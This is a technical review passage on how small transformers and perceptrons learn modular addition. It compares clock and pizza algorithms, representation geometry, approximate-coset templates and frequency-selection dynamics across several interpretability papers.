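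Zhong and colleagues explain the pattern by the relative strength of attention and the linear layers. A network with strong attention can easily multiply and learns the clock, but when attention is weak, the linear layers dominate and the network learns the pizza. Widening the network strengthens the linear layers, whose outputs become longer vectors, but each attention weight is still a single number. With two inputs and four heads, the network has only four such numbers for each pair of inputs, regardless of width.

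They formed this conjecture to fit a pattern they had already seen. The sweep can't isolate the cause of the width effect, because embeddings, heads and neurons all grow together. Wider networks might learn the pizza algorithm more often because more neurons double an angle more accurately, as the numerical-integration account implies. Varying the number of neurons and the number of heads separately would help decide between these explanations. Zhong and colleagues place the clock's multiplication in attention, while Yip and colleagues, summarizing the same algorithm, place it in the layer of neurons.

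Extending the phase diagram's boundary to width 1,024, outside the range of the sweep, suggests that even a network with ordinary attention could learn the pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues trained such networks and, "after several tries", found a circular one with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995, making it as clear an example of the pizza algorithm as Model A. They don't report the results of the other tries, so this shows that the algorithm is possible at that setting, but not that it is typical.

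### The networks that the diagram leaves out

The main phase diagram includes only the networks that passed the circularity test described earlier, about a third of the successful one-layer networks. The corresponding plots for deeper networks include about a tenth.

Such a strict filter could distort the results, especially if it removes more runs in some regions than in others. Zhong and colleagues observed non-circular networks at low attention rates, so the filter may remove more runs from the pizza side. The pattern in their one-layer results was noisier without the filter.

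However, the circularity filter probably didn't create the boundary. Zhong and colleagues ran two further experiments, one with separate embeddings for the two inputs and one with an equals sign added to the input. Circularity is not well defined in these set-ups, so they plotted every run that reached 100% accuracy, and the results were very similar to those of the main sweep. The shift in scores therefore seems to extend beyond the networks in the filtered diagram. The meaning of the scores is less certain for non-circular networks, because the clock and pizza formulas both assume circles, and a non-circular network could have pizza-like scores while using a third method.

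### Spread between seeds

Every run in the main sweep had a different value of α, so no two runs differ only in their seed. This is a serious gap for the question of path dependence, because the sweep can't show whether α and width are enough to predict which algorithm a network learns, or whether the result also depends on chance in the starting weights or training.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* fills part of this gap. It reports both scores for many networks trained at fixed settings, and computes gradient symmetricity from all of the more than 205,000 triples instead of a sample. Networks with ordinary attention varied widely on both scores and overlapped considerably with constant-attention networks, so neither score can always be used to distinguish the two groups.

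The groups still differed on average, particularly in gradient symmetricity. The paper measures the gap between two groups by their maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions. Constant and ordinary attention were 0.78 apart on gradient symmetricity and 0.21 apart on distance irrelevance. For comparison, two kinds of perceptron at nearly opposite extremes were 1.35 and 1.25 apart. The paper's text describes the two attention groups as very close. This is fair for distance irrelevance but hard to reconcile with the 0.78 for gradient symmetricity, which the paper's table labels a very strong difference.

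Different training settings may explain part of the gap between the groups. The networks with ordinary attention were trained with three times the learning rate and 25 times the weight decay of those with constant attention. The settings were the same within each group, so they don't explain the spread there.

A wide spread in distance irrelevance doesn't prove that the seed changes the algorithm. According to *On the geometry and topology of representations*, which treats clock and pizza as versions of one computation, a network's distance irrelevance depends partly on how well its frequencies complement one another. Some sets make up for the pizza's weak pairs better than others, so two pizza networks could score differently because they use different frequencies.

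In other architectures, the seed hardly affects distance irrelevance. Sager and colleagues measured values between 0.976 and 0.990 for every seed and every learning rule in their perceptrons for addition mod 31. They also checked directly for a pizza component by adding the pizza's terms to a trigonometric fit of the logits. The added terms explained at most another 0.12% of the variance, compared with 19% for artificial logits built from the pizza formula.

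### Clock-like scores without attention

Sager and colleagues' perceptrons have no attention, yet their distance irrelevance is higher than Model B's. A network therefore doesn't need attention to get a clock-like score, which complicates Zhong and colleagues' explanation.

In an appendix, Zhong and colleagues describe several networks without attention, all 256 units wide and trained on the same data as the transformers. Networks that added the two embeddings and passed the sum through one hidden layer had a range of scores. A second hidden layer made them more pizza-like, with lower distance irrelevance and higher circularity. Networks that placed the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them tended to have very high distance irrelevance, and more of them were non-circular. One circular example had a logit pattern similar but not identical to the clock's, and Zhong and colleagues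 left identifying its algorithm for future work.

The algorithm a network learns may depend on how easily its neurons can treat the two inputs differently, and attention may be only one way to make this possible. Side-by-side embeddings give each neuron separate weights for a and b, while constant attention makes it respond mainly to their sum. This would explain the results for both the transformers and the simpler networks, but it is a conjecture made after the fact.

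*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) instead attributes the pizza to excess freedom in standard transformers, which lets them settle on fragmented solutions rather than the clock. To test the role of that freedom in grokking, the paper replaced learned attention with uniform attention in networks with layer normalization, a step that rescales the network's internal activity. All seeds reached 100% peak held-out accuracy without the usual grokking delay. So learned attention is unnecessary for solving the task, and removing it can speed up generalization, but neither accuracy nor speed shows which algorithm the networks learned. The sweep only partly supports the paper's account of the pizza, because extra width favoured the pizza, but so did removing the freedom to vary attention.

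### Ease of expression and the outcome of training

An architecture can make an algorithm impossible or difficult to build, or it can influence which of two available algorithms training reaches. The attention sweep mainly shows the first, an effect that is not evidence of path dependence. At α = 0, the attention step can't multiply. As α rises, multiplication becomes possible and then requires steadily smaller weights, and the clock becomes more common.

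The pizza algorithm learned at width 1,024 is better evidence about the second. A network of that width with ordinary attention can reproduce a narrower clock network by leaving most of its units unused, yet training still produced a pizza. Both computations also seem to have been possible in the run mentioned earlier, where a pizza-like pattern faded as the clock took over.

The experiments with simpler networks contain an even cleaner comparison, although Zhong and colleagues do not present it this way. One of their networks adds the embeddings but has a separate embedding table for each input, so it can express the same functions as the network with side-by-side embeddings. Suppose the first layer of the side-by-side network computes P·E_a + R·E_b, where P and R are its weights for the two inputs. The adding network can store P·E_a in one table and R·E_b in the other, and pass on their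 sum unchanged. The side-by-side network can also reproduce any function of the adding network, because 256 dimensions are enough to give each of the 59 numbers its own direction. Yet after the same training, the network with separate tables behaved much like the adding network with one shared table, and not like the side-by-side network. The arrangement of the weights can therefore affect which solution training reaches, even when the possible solutions are the same.

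That still isn't path dependence, because the same function can require a different total weight in each arrangement, and weight decay acts until the end of training. The attention rate would be a convenient way to run the sharper test described earlier. An experimenter could train networks at α = 0 until they learned the pizza algorithm, then raise α to 1 and see whether they kept it. The settings would be ones where networks with ordinary attention from the start learn the clock algorithm.

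## Comparisons of many networks: whether clock and pizza are one algorithm

The attention sweep sorted networks into clocks and pizzas on the assumption that these are two different algorithms. *On the geometry and topology of representations*, by Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja, Gavin McCracken and colleagues, disputes this, arguing that transformers with constant attention and those with ordinary attention arrange the two inputs in the same geometric shape and compute the sum from it in the same way. Much of the same group had already argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all networks trained on the task follow one abstract template. These are separate claims, since networks could follow the same template with different internal steps.

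### One formula for a neuron

The claim about shape concerns the first layer of neurons just before the ReLU, when each neuron has only added up its weighted inputs. According to *On the geometry and topology of representations*, the total in nearly every neuron is close to

N(a, b) = cos(wa + φL) + cos(wb + φR)

Here w is 2πk/p as before, and the phases φL and φR set which values of a and b activate the neuron most. The paper calls this a simple neuron. It adds a wave in a to a wave in b without multiplying them. If attention had already done the clock's multiplication, the total would instead be a single wave in a + b.

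Suppose that the two phases are equal in every neuron. The addition formula for cosines then gives

N(a, b) = (cos wa + cos wb) · cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) · sin φ

The two brackets are the same for every neuron of that frequency, and only the multipliers cos φ and sin φ change. So a hundred such neurons carry only two independent numbers for each pair of inputs. These numbers are twice the coordinates of the pizza algorithm's midpoint, and they fill a flat disc when plotted for all pairs.

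If the two phases are unrelated, nothing can be grouped:

N(a, b) = cos wa · cos φL − sin wa · sin φL + cos wb · cos φR − sin wb · sin φR

The neurons now carry four independent numbers, cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. The first two trace a circle as a varies, and the other two trace a circle as b varies. Together the circles form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, in four-dimensional space. Adding the two cosines and adding the two sines projects this torus onto the disc.

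The paper's main theorem states these two results for a group of neurons with the same frequency. The paper also notes that the clock's circle can't occur under the theorem's assumptions. This is true, but it follows directly from assuming that each neuron is the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, because no such sum can be a wave in a + b. Only measurements on trained networks can show whether their neurons have this form.

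The change from disc to torus is gradual, so trained networks can also lie between the two cases. If a neuron's phases differ by an angle δ, the same algebra shows that a share sin²(δ/2) of its variance lies outside the disc. This share is about 1% when the phases differ by 11 degrees and averages 50% when they are unrelated.

### From phases to logits

The phases also determine which logits come out. Take a set of neurons with the same phase difference δ and with φL spread evenly around the circle. If each neuron's output phase is the sum of its two input phases, the integral of Yip and colleagues gives a logit proportional to

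|cos(w(a − b)/2 + δ/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

With δ = 0 this is the pizza formula, whose weak pairs lie nearly opposite each other on the circle. Any other δ makes different pairs weak. Zhong and colleagues show a pizza network of this kind, in which the two inputs have separate embedding tables. On one frequency the two circles did not line up, which shifted the pattern of correct logits by ten steps.

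If the neurons have many different values of δ, the pairs that are weak for some neurons are strong for others. If those values are also evenly spread, the first factor averages out to a constant, leaving cos(w(a + b − c)), the clock's logit. A network can therefore produce the clock's output using only sums of waves and a ReLU, without attention.

This may explain why perceptrons with side-by-side embeddings get clock-like scores. They have separate weights for a and b, so a neuron's two phases can differ freely. In a perceptron that adds two embeddings from one shared table, every neuron treats a and b alike, so the phases have to agree. *On the geometry and topology of representations* therefore concludes that gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance only detect whether neurons have different phases for the two inputs.

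### Neurons from hundreds of networks

To find out which phases networks learn, the paper examines four architectures, each with one layer of neurons, trained on addition mod 59. Two are transformers, one with constant attention and one with ordinary attention. The other two are perceptrons, one that adds the embeddings and one that concatenates them. The main text gives a total of 703 networks across the four architectures, but two appendices give 703 of each, which would make 2,812. The larger total seems more likely, since 703 can't be divided equally among four architectures.

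For each neuron, the experimenters recorded the pair (a, b) that activates it most. A simple neuron with equal phases peaks on the diagonal a = b, so the peak's distance from the diagonal indicates how far the phases differ. They repeated the analysis using the centre of mass of each neuron's activity. They then compared architectures by maximum mean discrepancy, the distance between distributions introduced in the last section.

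| Architectures compared | Distance, by peak | Distance, by centre of mass |
|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| Constant attention and adding perceptron | 0.097 | 0.058 |
| Ordinary attention and adding perceptron | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| Constant attention and side-by-side perceptron | 0.199 | 0.213 |
| Ordinary attention and side-by-side perceptron | 0.172 | 0.195 |

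A figure caption in the paper gives 0.0237 and 0.0181 for the first row, but the appendix table gives 0.0338 and 0.0210. The table is safer for comparisons because all its values come from the same calculation. With either set of values, the two kinds of transformer are much closer to each other than to either perceptron.

The difference between them is still statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.0084 for the centre of mass and a smaller one for the peak. But with 20,000 points sampled from each distribution, a test can detect differences that hardly matter, so I would go by the size of the distance, which is small.

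The result for ordinary attention is more informative than the one for constant attention. Constant attention adds the two inputs, apart from the skip connection, so it was almost inevitable that its neurons would have similar phases. With ordinary attention, a network can weight the inputs differently or multiply them, but its neurons still stayed near the diagonal.

This comparison pools the neurons of all networks with the same architecture, which limits what it can show about path dependence. If half the networks had perfectly aligned neurons and the other half had scattered ones, the pool could look the same as if every network had a mixture. A small distance between pools therefore doesn't show that individual networks are alike.

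A second experiment avoids this problem by classifying the shapes in individual networks. It covers 100 seeds for each model, with one, two or three layers of neurons. Each group of neurons produces a cloud of points, and the experiment counts the holes in that cloud. A disc has no hole, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two independent loops and an enclosed hollow. In the first layer, both kinds of transformer and the adding perceptron mostly had discs, while the side-by-side perceptron had a torus. Later layers and the logits tended toward a circle.

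The hole-counting method can mistake a ring with a small hole for a disc, and the paper gives this error as the reason the method sometimes reports discs in the logits. The error is less worrying in the first layer, where a clean clock would produce a circle with a large hole, which the method should find.

The most direct evidence comes from Models A and B, the two networks that started the debate. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues downloaded both models, which Zhong and colleagues had published, and analysed the first-layer neurons of one frequency in each. In both models, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance and the points formed the disc associated with the pizza, even though Model B is the standard example of a clock. By the estimate above, the phases of Model B's neurons typically differed by less than about 12 degrees.

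In the side-by-side perceptron, four components each explained about 25% of the variance, as expected for a torus. The paper still places this network in the same family, since the disc is a projection of the torus. This is a weak form of unity, because the torus is just the two embedding circles kept side by side, so anything a layer computes from them by scaling and adding is a projection of it.

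The projection also loses information, because it sends all pairs of inputs that lie opposite each other on the circle to the centre of the disc, whatever their sums, while the torus keeps them apart. This leaves one difference between architectures, which affects which sums a network can get right with a single circle.

### What the disc leaves unexplained

The measurements of gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance are still valid. Even if Models A and B have the same disc shape in their first layer, that does not explain why these measurements separated them so clearly.

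Part of the answer may be the small share of variance outside the disc. An appendix to *On the geometry and topology of representations* reports that a few first-layer neurons in networks with ordinary attention contain a wave in a + b on top of the simple-neuron formula, and it describes attention as a weak nonlinearity. These networks therefore do some clock-style multiplication, and even a small contribution could matter if the output weights amplify it. Doubled circles, which evened out the logits in the pizza network of Yip and colleagues, could also hide the dependence on a − b, but they would not explain why the gradients are asymmetric.

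Other findings suggest that networks don't need this extra part to get the answers right. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* replaced the neurons' totals with fitted waves, using simple-neuron waves in the first layer, across a grid of learning rates and weight decay strengths with ten seeds at each setting. Accuracy stayed at 100% over much of the grid. But pizza networks are accurate too, so accuracy can't show whether the replacement removed something clock-like. A sharper test would be to replace Model B's first-layer totals with their projection onto the disc and see whether its logits still don't depend on a − b.

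The networks in the large comparison were also trained differently from those of Zhong and colleagues. The newer networks trained on 90% of the table instead of 80%, in batches of 59 instead of all at once, and with a weak penalty on squared weights instead of strong weight decay. According to the general list of settings, they had 1,024 neurons, twice as many as Model B, although one appendix lists 512. Wider networks were more pizza-like in the attention sweep, so the extra width could explain some of the similarity, but it can't explain Model B's disc.

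The older scores also still separate the two kinds of transformer on average. *On the geometry and topology of representations* attributes the wide spread among networks with ordinary attention both to their frequencies and to how far their neurons depart from equal phases. The second explanation partly supports the opposing view, because it means that phases vary between networks in a way that affects the logits.

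A shorter paper by the same group, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues' *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, leaves more room for both clock and pizza. It reports that both architectures contain both patterns, with pizza neurons in the first layer and clock-like waves in a + b in later layers and the logits. The waves that Nanda and colleagues found in the neurons' output are consistent with simple neurons before the ReLU, since the ReLU can double a wave's frequency. Simple neurons don't explain the two attention heads in which Nanda and colleagues traced multiplication directly.

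Zhong and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply.

### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

The broader claim, that all these networks follow one template, is named after the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets us split a sum modulo a large number into sums modulo its factors, provided that the factors have no common divisor other than 1. For example, since 91 is 7 × 13, we can split 60 + 41 modulo 91 into one sum modulo 7 and another modulo 13.

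- Modulo 7, the inputs are 4 and 6, and their sum is 3. The answer must be one of 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on.
- Modulo 13, the inputs are 8 and 2, and their sum is 10. The answer must be one of 10, 23, 36, 49 and so on.

The answer is 10, the only number on both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by a given number. A neuron can represent cosets with a wave. For p = 91, a wave of frequency 13 repeats every seven numbers, so it has the same value for all numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 7.

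Most experiments use a prime p, which has no such factors. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* therefore introduces approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle of a given frequency. For the earlier example with p = 7, where 5 + 4 = 2, the table below lists the answer and its immediate neighbours on each circle.

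| Frequency | Order around the circle | Within one step of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3 | 5, 2, 6 |
| 3 | 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2 | 4, 2, 0 |

Only 2 appears in every row. A network does a soft version of this. Each frequency raises the logits of a whole neighbourhood, and the number in all the neighbourhoods gets the highest total.

How many frequencies does that take? The paper models the logits as a sum of m waves with randomly chosen frequencies. It estimates that the correct answer leads every wrong one by more than ηm, with probability at least ρ, if

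m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/η) − 1)

For a probability of one half and η of about 0.16, this reduces to m > ln p, or m > 4.1 for p = 59 and m > 8.5 for p = 4,999. The logarithm appears because each additional random frequency leaves only a fraction of the wrong answers still close to the correct one. The derivation uses several approximations, and the paper calls the result a heuristic in a worked example.

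The measured numbers of frequencies agree with it. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained transformers with p up to 4,013 and perceptrons with p up to 4,999, and a logarithmic curve fitted the counts well in each architecture. They report that the curves for constant and ordinary attention are nearly identical.

Perceptrons with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding are an exception. They receive each number as its own input and use all of the available frequencies. Adding an embedding or another layer reduces the frequencies used to a handful, and the paper describes the reason as unknown.

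The logarithmic count is a real prediction, but the rest of the template rules out very little. The paper proves that simple neurons activate on approximate cosets. According to its appendix, the proof is easy because any wave satisfies the definition. Clock and pizza networks both satisfy it, so finding approximate cosets in both can't show that they carry out the same steps.

McCracken and colleagues proposed the template after first expecting networks to learn the exact theorem when p has factors. For p = 66, networks preferred frequencies that correspond to exact cosets, which supports the connection. But they often learned only one such frequency, along with others that match no factor, and the exact theorem needs more than one factor. The neurons for the two kinds of frequency also looked similar, so the researchers widened the definition to include both.

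### Rival descriptions of networks that compose permutations

Researchers had a similar disagreement about networks that learn to compose permutations (rearrangements of a few objects). Chughtai and colleagues described those networks in terms of representations. A representation assigns a matrix R(g) to each permutation g, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. On this account, the network effectively multiplies R(a) by R(b) and scores each candidate answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of R(a)R(b)R(c)⁻¹, which is highest when c is correct. For modular addition, R(t) is a rotation by the angle wt and the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock is one case of this more general algorithm.

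In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) analysed networks trained on the same kind of task and described them in terms of cosets instead. Suppose a and b are permutations of three objects, where b moves the object in position 1 to position 2, and a moves whatever is in position 2 to position 3. Doing b and then a moves the first object to position 3. Only two of the six permutations do this, and they form a coset. Tracking a second object in the same way leaves only one permutation.

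The coset and representation accounts overlap, although *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* treats the first as a refutation of the second. Whether a permutation moves the object in position 1 to position 3 can be written as 1 or 0 in a table with a row and a column for each position. The complete table is a permutation matrix, and permutation matrices are a representation. The same numbers in a network's weights can therefore be evidence of coset membership or of matrix entries. To decide between the accounts, researchers need to know what the network does with those numbers, in particular whether it multiplies matrices.

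The paper is also not a neutral comparison, because it proposes approximate cosets as the common structure for all tasks of this type. One of its arguments against representations is that about 5% of the embedding weights in some networks lie outside the range from −1 to 1, whereas the entries of a rotation matrix never do. This is weak evidence, since a network can store a matrix at any scale, and the paper itself suggests that the embeddings may hold scaled projections of such matrices. The paper leaves tasks between modular addition and full permutation to future work. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, looked for a description that would unify the two accounts.

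### What has to match

In both disputes, researchers can agree on the measurements and still disagree about whether two networks use the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* defends a broad criterion by comparing the template to breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a network of connected points. Breadth-first search is the same algorithm whichever data structures programmers use to implement it, and the paper treats clock and pizza circuits as different implementations of the template in the same way.

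The comparison is not convincing, because the template doesn't specify steps as precisely as breadth-first search does. It mostly specifies that a few waves should agree at the right answer. An appendix places the template at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level, which concerns what problem a system solves. How the system solves it belongs to his algorithmic level.

Zhong and colleagues use a narrower criterion, the factor in a − b that marks the pizza's logits. *On the geometry and topology of representations* looks at the shape of the first-layer representation instead. The choice of criterion changes which networks belong together:

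| Property | Model A, constant attention | Model B, ordinary attention | Side-by-side perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up waves that agree at the answer | yes | yes | yes |
| Shape in the first layer | disc | disc | torus |
| Correct logit depends strongly on a − b | yes | no | no |
| Responds alike to shifts in either embedding | yes | no | no |

Model B resembles Model A in the shape of its first layer, but its outputs and gradients are closer to those of the perceptron, which has no attention.

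If an algorithm is the sequence of steps from inputs to answer, the evidence suggests that Models A and B use related algorithms, but it doesn't establish that the two are identical. Both models begin mainly by adding waves in a and b and passing the sum through a ReLU. It also seems wrong to say that Model B multiplies in attention and then has little left to compute. But networks with ordinary attention still do some multiplication, and nobody has shown that it is irrelevant to Model B's logits.

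To study path dependence, researchers need a criterion for "the same algorithm" that is narrow enough for training to make a difference. If every accurate network that adds up a few waves counts as the same, two training runs could hardly end in different algorithms, and the absence of path dependence would follow from the definition. Phases are more useful because researchers can measure them in each network and they vary continuously. An experimenter could compare the phase differences of networks with the same architecture but different seeds or earlier training, without first deciding which are clocks.

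## Training dynamics: how the starting weights choose the frequencies

The five networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition mod 113 had the same architecture but ended up with different frequencies. When the modulus is prime, no frequency is easier to learn than another, so the choice must depend on something random. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, by Jianliang He, Leda Wang and colleagues, traces the choice to the starting weights of each neuron.

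### What a neuron starts with

He et al. study a perceptron with one layer of neurons and no trainable embedding. Each neuron has an input weight for every number from 0 to p − 1 and an output weight for every candidate answer. It adds its input weights for a and b, applies an activation function such as ReLU, and multiplies the result by its output weights.

The weights are random at first, but any list of p numbers is the sum of a constant and (p − 1)/2 waves, one for each frequency. A random neuron therefore contains a little of every frequency. For frequency k, with w = 2πk/p as before, its weights contain the waves

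input weight of the number t: u · cos(wt + φ)

output weight of the answer c: v · cos(wc + ψ)

Here u and v are the sizes of the two waves, and φ and ψ are their phases.

He and colleagues trained 512 ReLU neurons on the complete table for p = 23. By the end, each neuron had essentially one frequency left, and its output phase ψ was twice its input phase φ, the same doubling that Yip and colleagues found in transformers. The misalignment D = 2φ − ψ measures how far a frequency is from this arrangement. At D = 0, the neuron raises the correct answer's logit as much as waves of that size can. At 90 degrees, it has no effect on that logit on average, and beyond 90 degrees it lowers the logit.

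### The growth equations

Early in training, the sizes and the misalignment of each frequency in a neuron approximately follow three equations, in which a prime mark means the rate of change:

u′ = 2p · u · v · cos D

v′ = p · u² · cos D

D′ = −p · (4v + u²/v) · sin D

(The paper prints a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its own equations for the two phases give a plus.)

The first two equations contain products because the theory uses neurons that square their input. The squared wave has a size proportional to u², which determines how fast the output weights change. The input weights change at a rate that depends on both u and v, since changing them has a larger effect when the neuron is active and has strong output weights. The third equation moves D toward zero, faster when the waves are larger, and the waves grow faster as their alignment improves.

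The derivation assumes very small starting weights, so that the network still gives every answer nearly the same probability. It also assumes that the network trains on the whole table, without weight decay and in infinitely small steps. The scale of the starting weights also affects grokking itself, which a later section discusses.

To see the effect of size alone, suppose that the phases are already aligned and u = √2 · v. The sizes approach this ratio anyway as they grow, because the equations keep u² − 2v² constant. The second equation then becomes v′ = 2p · v², so growth is proportional to the square of the size. With time in units that remove the factor 2p, a wave that starts at v₀ has the size v₀/(1 − v₀t) at time t. A head start of 10% grows as follows:

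| Time | Wave starting at 1.0 | Wave starting at 1.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 110 | 11 |

If growth were proportional to size, as with compound interest, the ratio would stay at 1.1. Under the actual formula, the larger wave's size becomes infinite shortly after time 0.9. This doesn't happen in a real network, because the equations stop applying once the weights are large enough to change its predictions.

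Phase matters in a similar way. Take three frequencies whose input and output waves all start at the same size, and solve the equations up to the moment when the aligned one has grown tenfold:

| Misalignment at the start | Growth of the output wave |
|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 10 times |
| 60 degrees | about 5 times |
| 120 degrees | about 1.6 times, after shrinking slightly |

He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, in which each frequency's ticket is its starting sizes and misalignment. Each frequency grows independently, because its equations contain no terms from the others, though the paper also describes the frequencies as competing. The neuron ends up with one frequency because that frequency outgrows the rest.

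They prove that if all frequencies start at the same size, then with high probability the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate the neuron, after a time roughly proportional to log p divided by p times the starting size. Their evidence that a larger start helps comes from simulations, in which they varied both size and misalignment and compared the waves after 10,000 steps.

The main gap between this theory and the trained networks is that the theory uses squaring neurons while the networks use ReLU. He et al. justify squaring by replacing the ReLU in a finished network. Accuracy stayed at 100% with a square or an absolute value, but fell to about 4% with the identity function. This makes squaring a good model of the finished computation but is weaker evidence about training. Doubling the input of a squaring neuron quadruples its output, while a ReLU neuron's output only doubles,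 so a frequency's early lead may grow more slowly with ReLU. The paper's theory covers ReLU only for a neuron that already has a single frequency, and finds that the neuron mostly keeps that frequency. Squaring neurons also train less reliably, because the same amplification acts between neurons and a few well-aligned ones outgrow all the others.

### Why the weights separate into waves

He and colleagues split the weights into waves from the start because researchers had already found waves in trained networks. Their approach doesn't explain why training should favour waves over some other pattern. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive the waves from the addition table.

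While the weights are small, the training data affect the learning signal mainly through simple statistics, which Wang and colleagues call probability signatures. The most important here is the probability of each combination of second input and answer, given the first input. If the first input is 3, the answer is always the second input shifted by 3, so this statistic describes a different shift for each value of the first input.

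A pattern keeps its shape under a shift by 1 if each entry is the previous entry times a fixed number ω. It then keeps its shape under every shift, because a shift by 3, for example, is three shifts by 1. After p steps the pattern is back at its first entry, so ω^p = 1. The only patterns that satisfy this are the waves that wind around a whole number of times, and these are the frequencies. At least at first, training changes each of these waves independently of the others, whereas it would mix any other set of patterns together.

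The same method predicts different patterns for other tasks. For XOR, which compares two numbers digit by digit in binary, the patterns that keep their shape consist of +1s and −1s instead of smooth waves. Wang and colleagues trained a network on XOR for the numbers 0 to 63 and found that the neurons that grew had such weights. This is good evidence for the explanation because the prediction didn't require looking inside a trained network.

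Their equations also include weight decay. In the simplest case, where the phases are aligned and all the waves in a neuron have the same size x, the equation is

x′ = Cx² − λx

where λ is the strength of weight decay and C depends on the task and the activation function. A wave larger than λ/C grows, and a smaller one shrinks. Weight decay therefore sets a threshold that a frequency has to pass early on. In an experiment with p = 113 and 2,000 neurons, most neurons shrank toward zero and the few that grew were close to pure waves.

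Wang and colleagues also checked whether their simplified equations predict the winning frequency in individual neurons. They started the simplified system and a real network from the same weights, with p = 7 and 50 neurons. About half of the neurons settled on a frequency, and the prediction was right for 93% of those. Guessing would be right about a third of the time, since p = 7 allows only three frequencies. The 93% figure is based on roughly 25 neurons in a very small problem, and Wang and colleagues say the approximation may not hold throughout training.

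### Combining the neurons by majority vote

A single neuron of one frequency gives poor answers. For a squaring neuron with aligned phases, the contribution to the logit of c is proportional to

cos²(w(a − b)/2) · [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

The first wave in the square brackets peaks at the correct answer. The other two are errors that depend on the neuron's phase φ. If many neurons share a frequency and their phases are spread evenly, the errors cancel and the correct wave adds up, much as in the numerical integration described by Yip et al. He et al. call this majority voting. The result is the pizza formula with its factor squared, because these neurons square the midpoint's coordinates instead of taking absolute values.

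The factor in a − b still raises the scores of some wrong answers when the network sums all its frequencies. If every frequency has the same strength, the total has a peak at a + b and peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. With p = 7 and the inputs 2 and 4, the scores before scaling are 2.5 for the correct answer 6, 0.75 for the wrong answers 4 and 1, and −1 for the rest. The inputs 1 and 5 give the same margin of 1.75, so using every frequency removes the difference between near and nearly opposite pairs. If the two inputs are equal, all three peaks fall on the correct answer.

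The vote works best with many frequencies. He and colleagues hand-built networks with 128 neurons and weights of a fixed size. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.03 with four and practically zero with all 11. Limiting the phases to a fifth of the circle raised the loss to 4.82, even with all 11 frequencies.

In their trained network, too, the 512 neurons together covered all 11 frequencies. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same even spread in a similar two-layer network. A different seed would change which neurons carry which frequency, but with so many neurons the network would still use every frequency. The lottery in each neuron therefore makes the circuits differ here, but it isn't enough to make whole networks use different frequencies.

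### Which frequencies survive in the whole network

Networks with a trainable embedding usually keep only a few frequencies. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied how the starting embedding affects which ones. They trained a perceptron on addition mod 59 that concatenated two 128-dimensional embeddings and passed them through two layers of 100 neurons. The random starting embedding contained all 29 frequencies at roughly similar strength, but only three to five remained after training.

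To separate the effect of the embedding from that of other random choices, they trained 50 networks from each of ten starting embeddings, varying the other starting weights and the choice of training cells. The stronger a frequency was in the starting embedding, the larger the share of runs in which it survived, with a correlation of 0.85. The embedding doesn't necessarily predict a single run that well, and strong frequencies sometimes disappeared.

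They also changed the starting strength directly. A frequency they made much stronger than the rest survived in nearly every run, and one they made much weaker rarely did. This is more convincing than the correlation because it shows that the starting strength affects the outcome.

Early growth also helped predict which frequencies survived. One explanation, from the theory of He and colleagues, is that growth depends on how well the embedding's phases match those of the later layers, which can't be determined from the embedding's strength alone. Ding and colleagues combined starting strength with growth at the fourth training step and classified frequencies as surviving or not with 83.8% accuracy. But if only three to five of 29 frequencies survive, always predicting disappearance would be right 83% to 90% of the time. The accuracy is impressive only if the test contained similar numbers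 of survivors and non-survivors, and Ding and colleagues don't report whether it did.

Whether a frequency survives also depends on how many the network needs. Ding and colleagues removed all but one frequency from the starting embedding, keeping the one that had ended up strongest in an earlier run. The network brought back some of the missing frequencies and finished with four. When they kept the two strongest, the network solved the task with just those two. Two frequencies chosen at random were not enough, and the network finished with at least three. Ding and colleagues conclude that the choice of frequencies isn't arbitrary. But the two strongest may also have separated right answers from wrong ones better than a random pair, so the experiment doesn't isolate the advantage of a good start.

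The number of surviving frequencies rose with the size of the embedding and fell as weight decay increased. Without weight decay, all the frequencies survived and the network failed to generalize. The next section covers which solution weight decay favours in the end.

Linear equations in which each frequency's growth depends on the strength of the others fitted the first 1,000 steps well. Some pairs of frequencies seemed to speed up each other's growth, and others to slow it. This goes beyond the account of He and colleagues, in which each frequency develops independently, but a good fit doesn't prove that the frequencies affect each other in this way.

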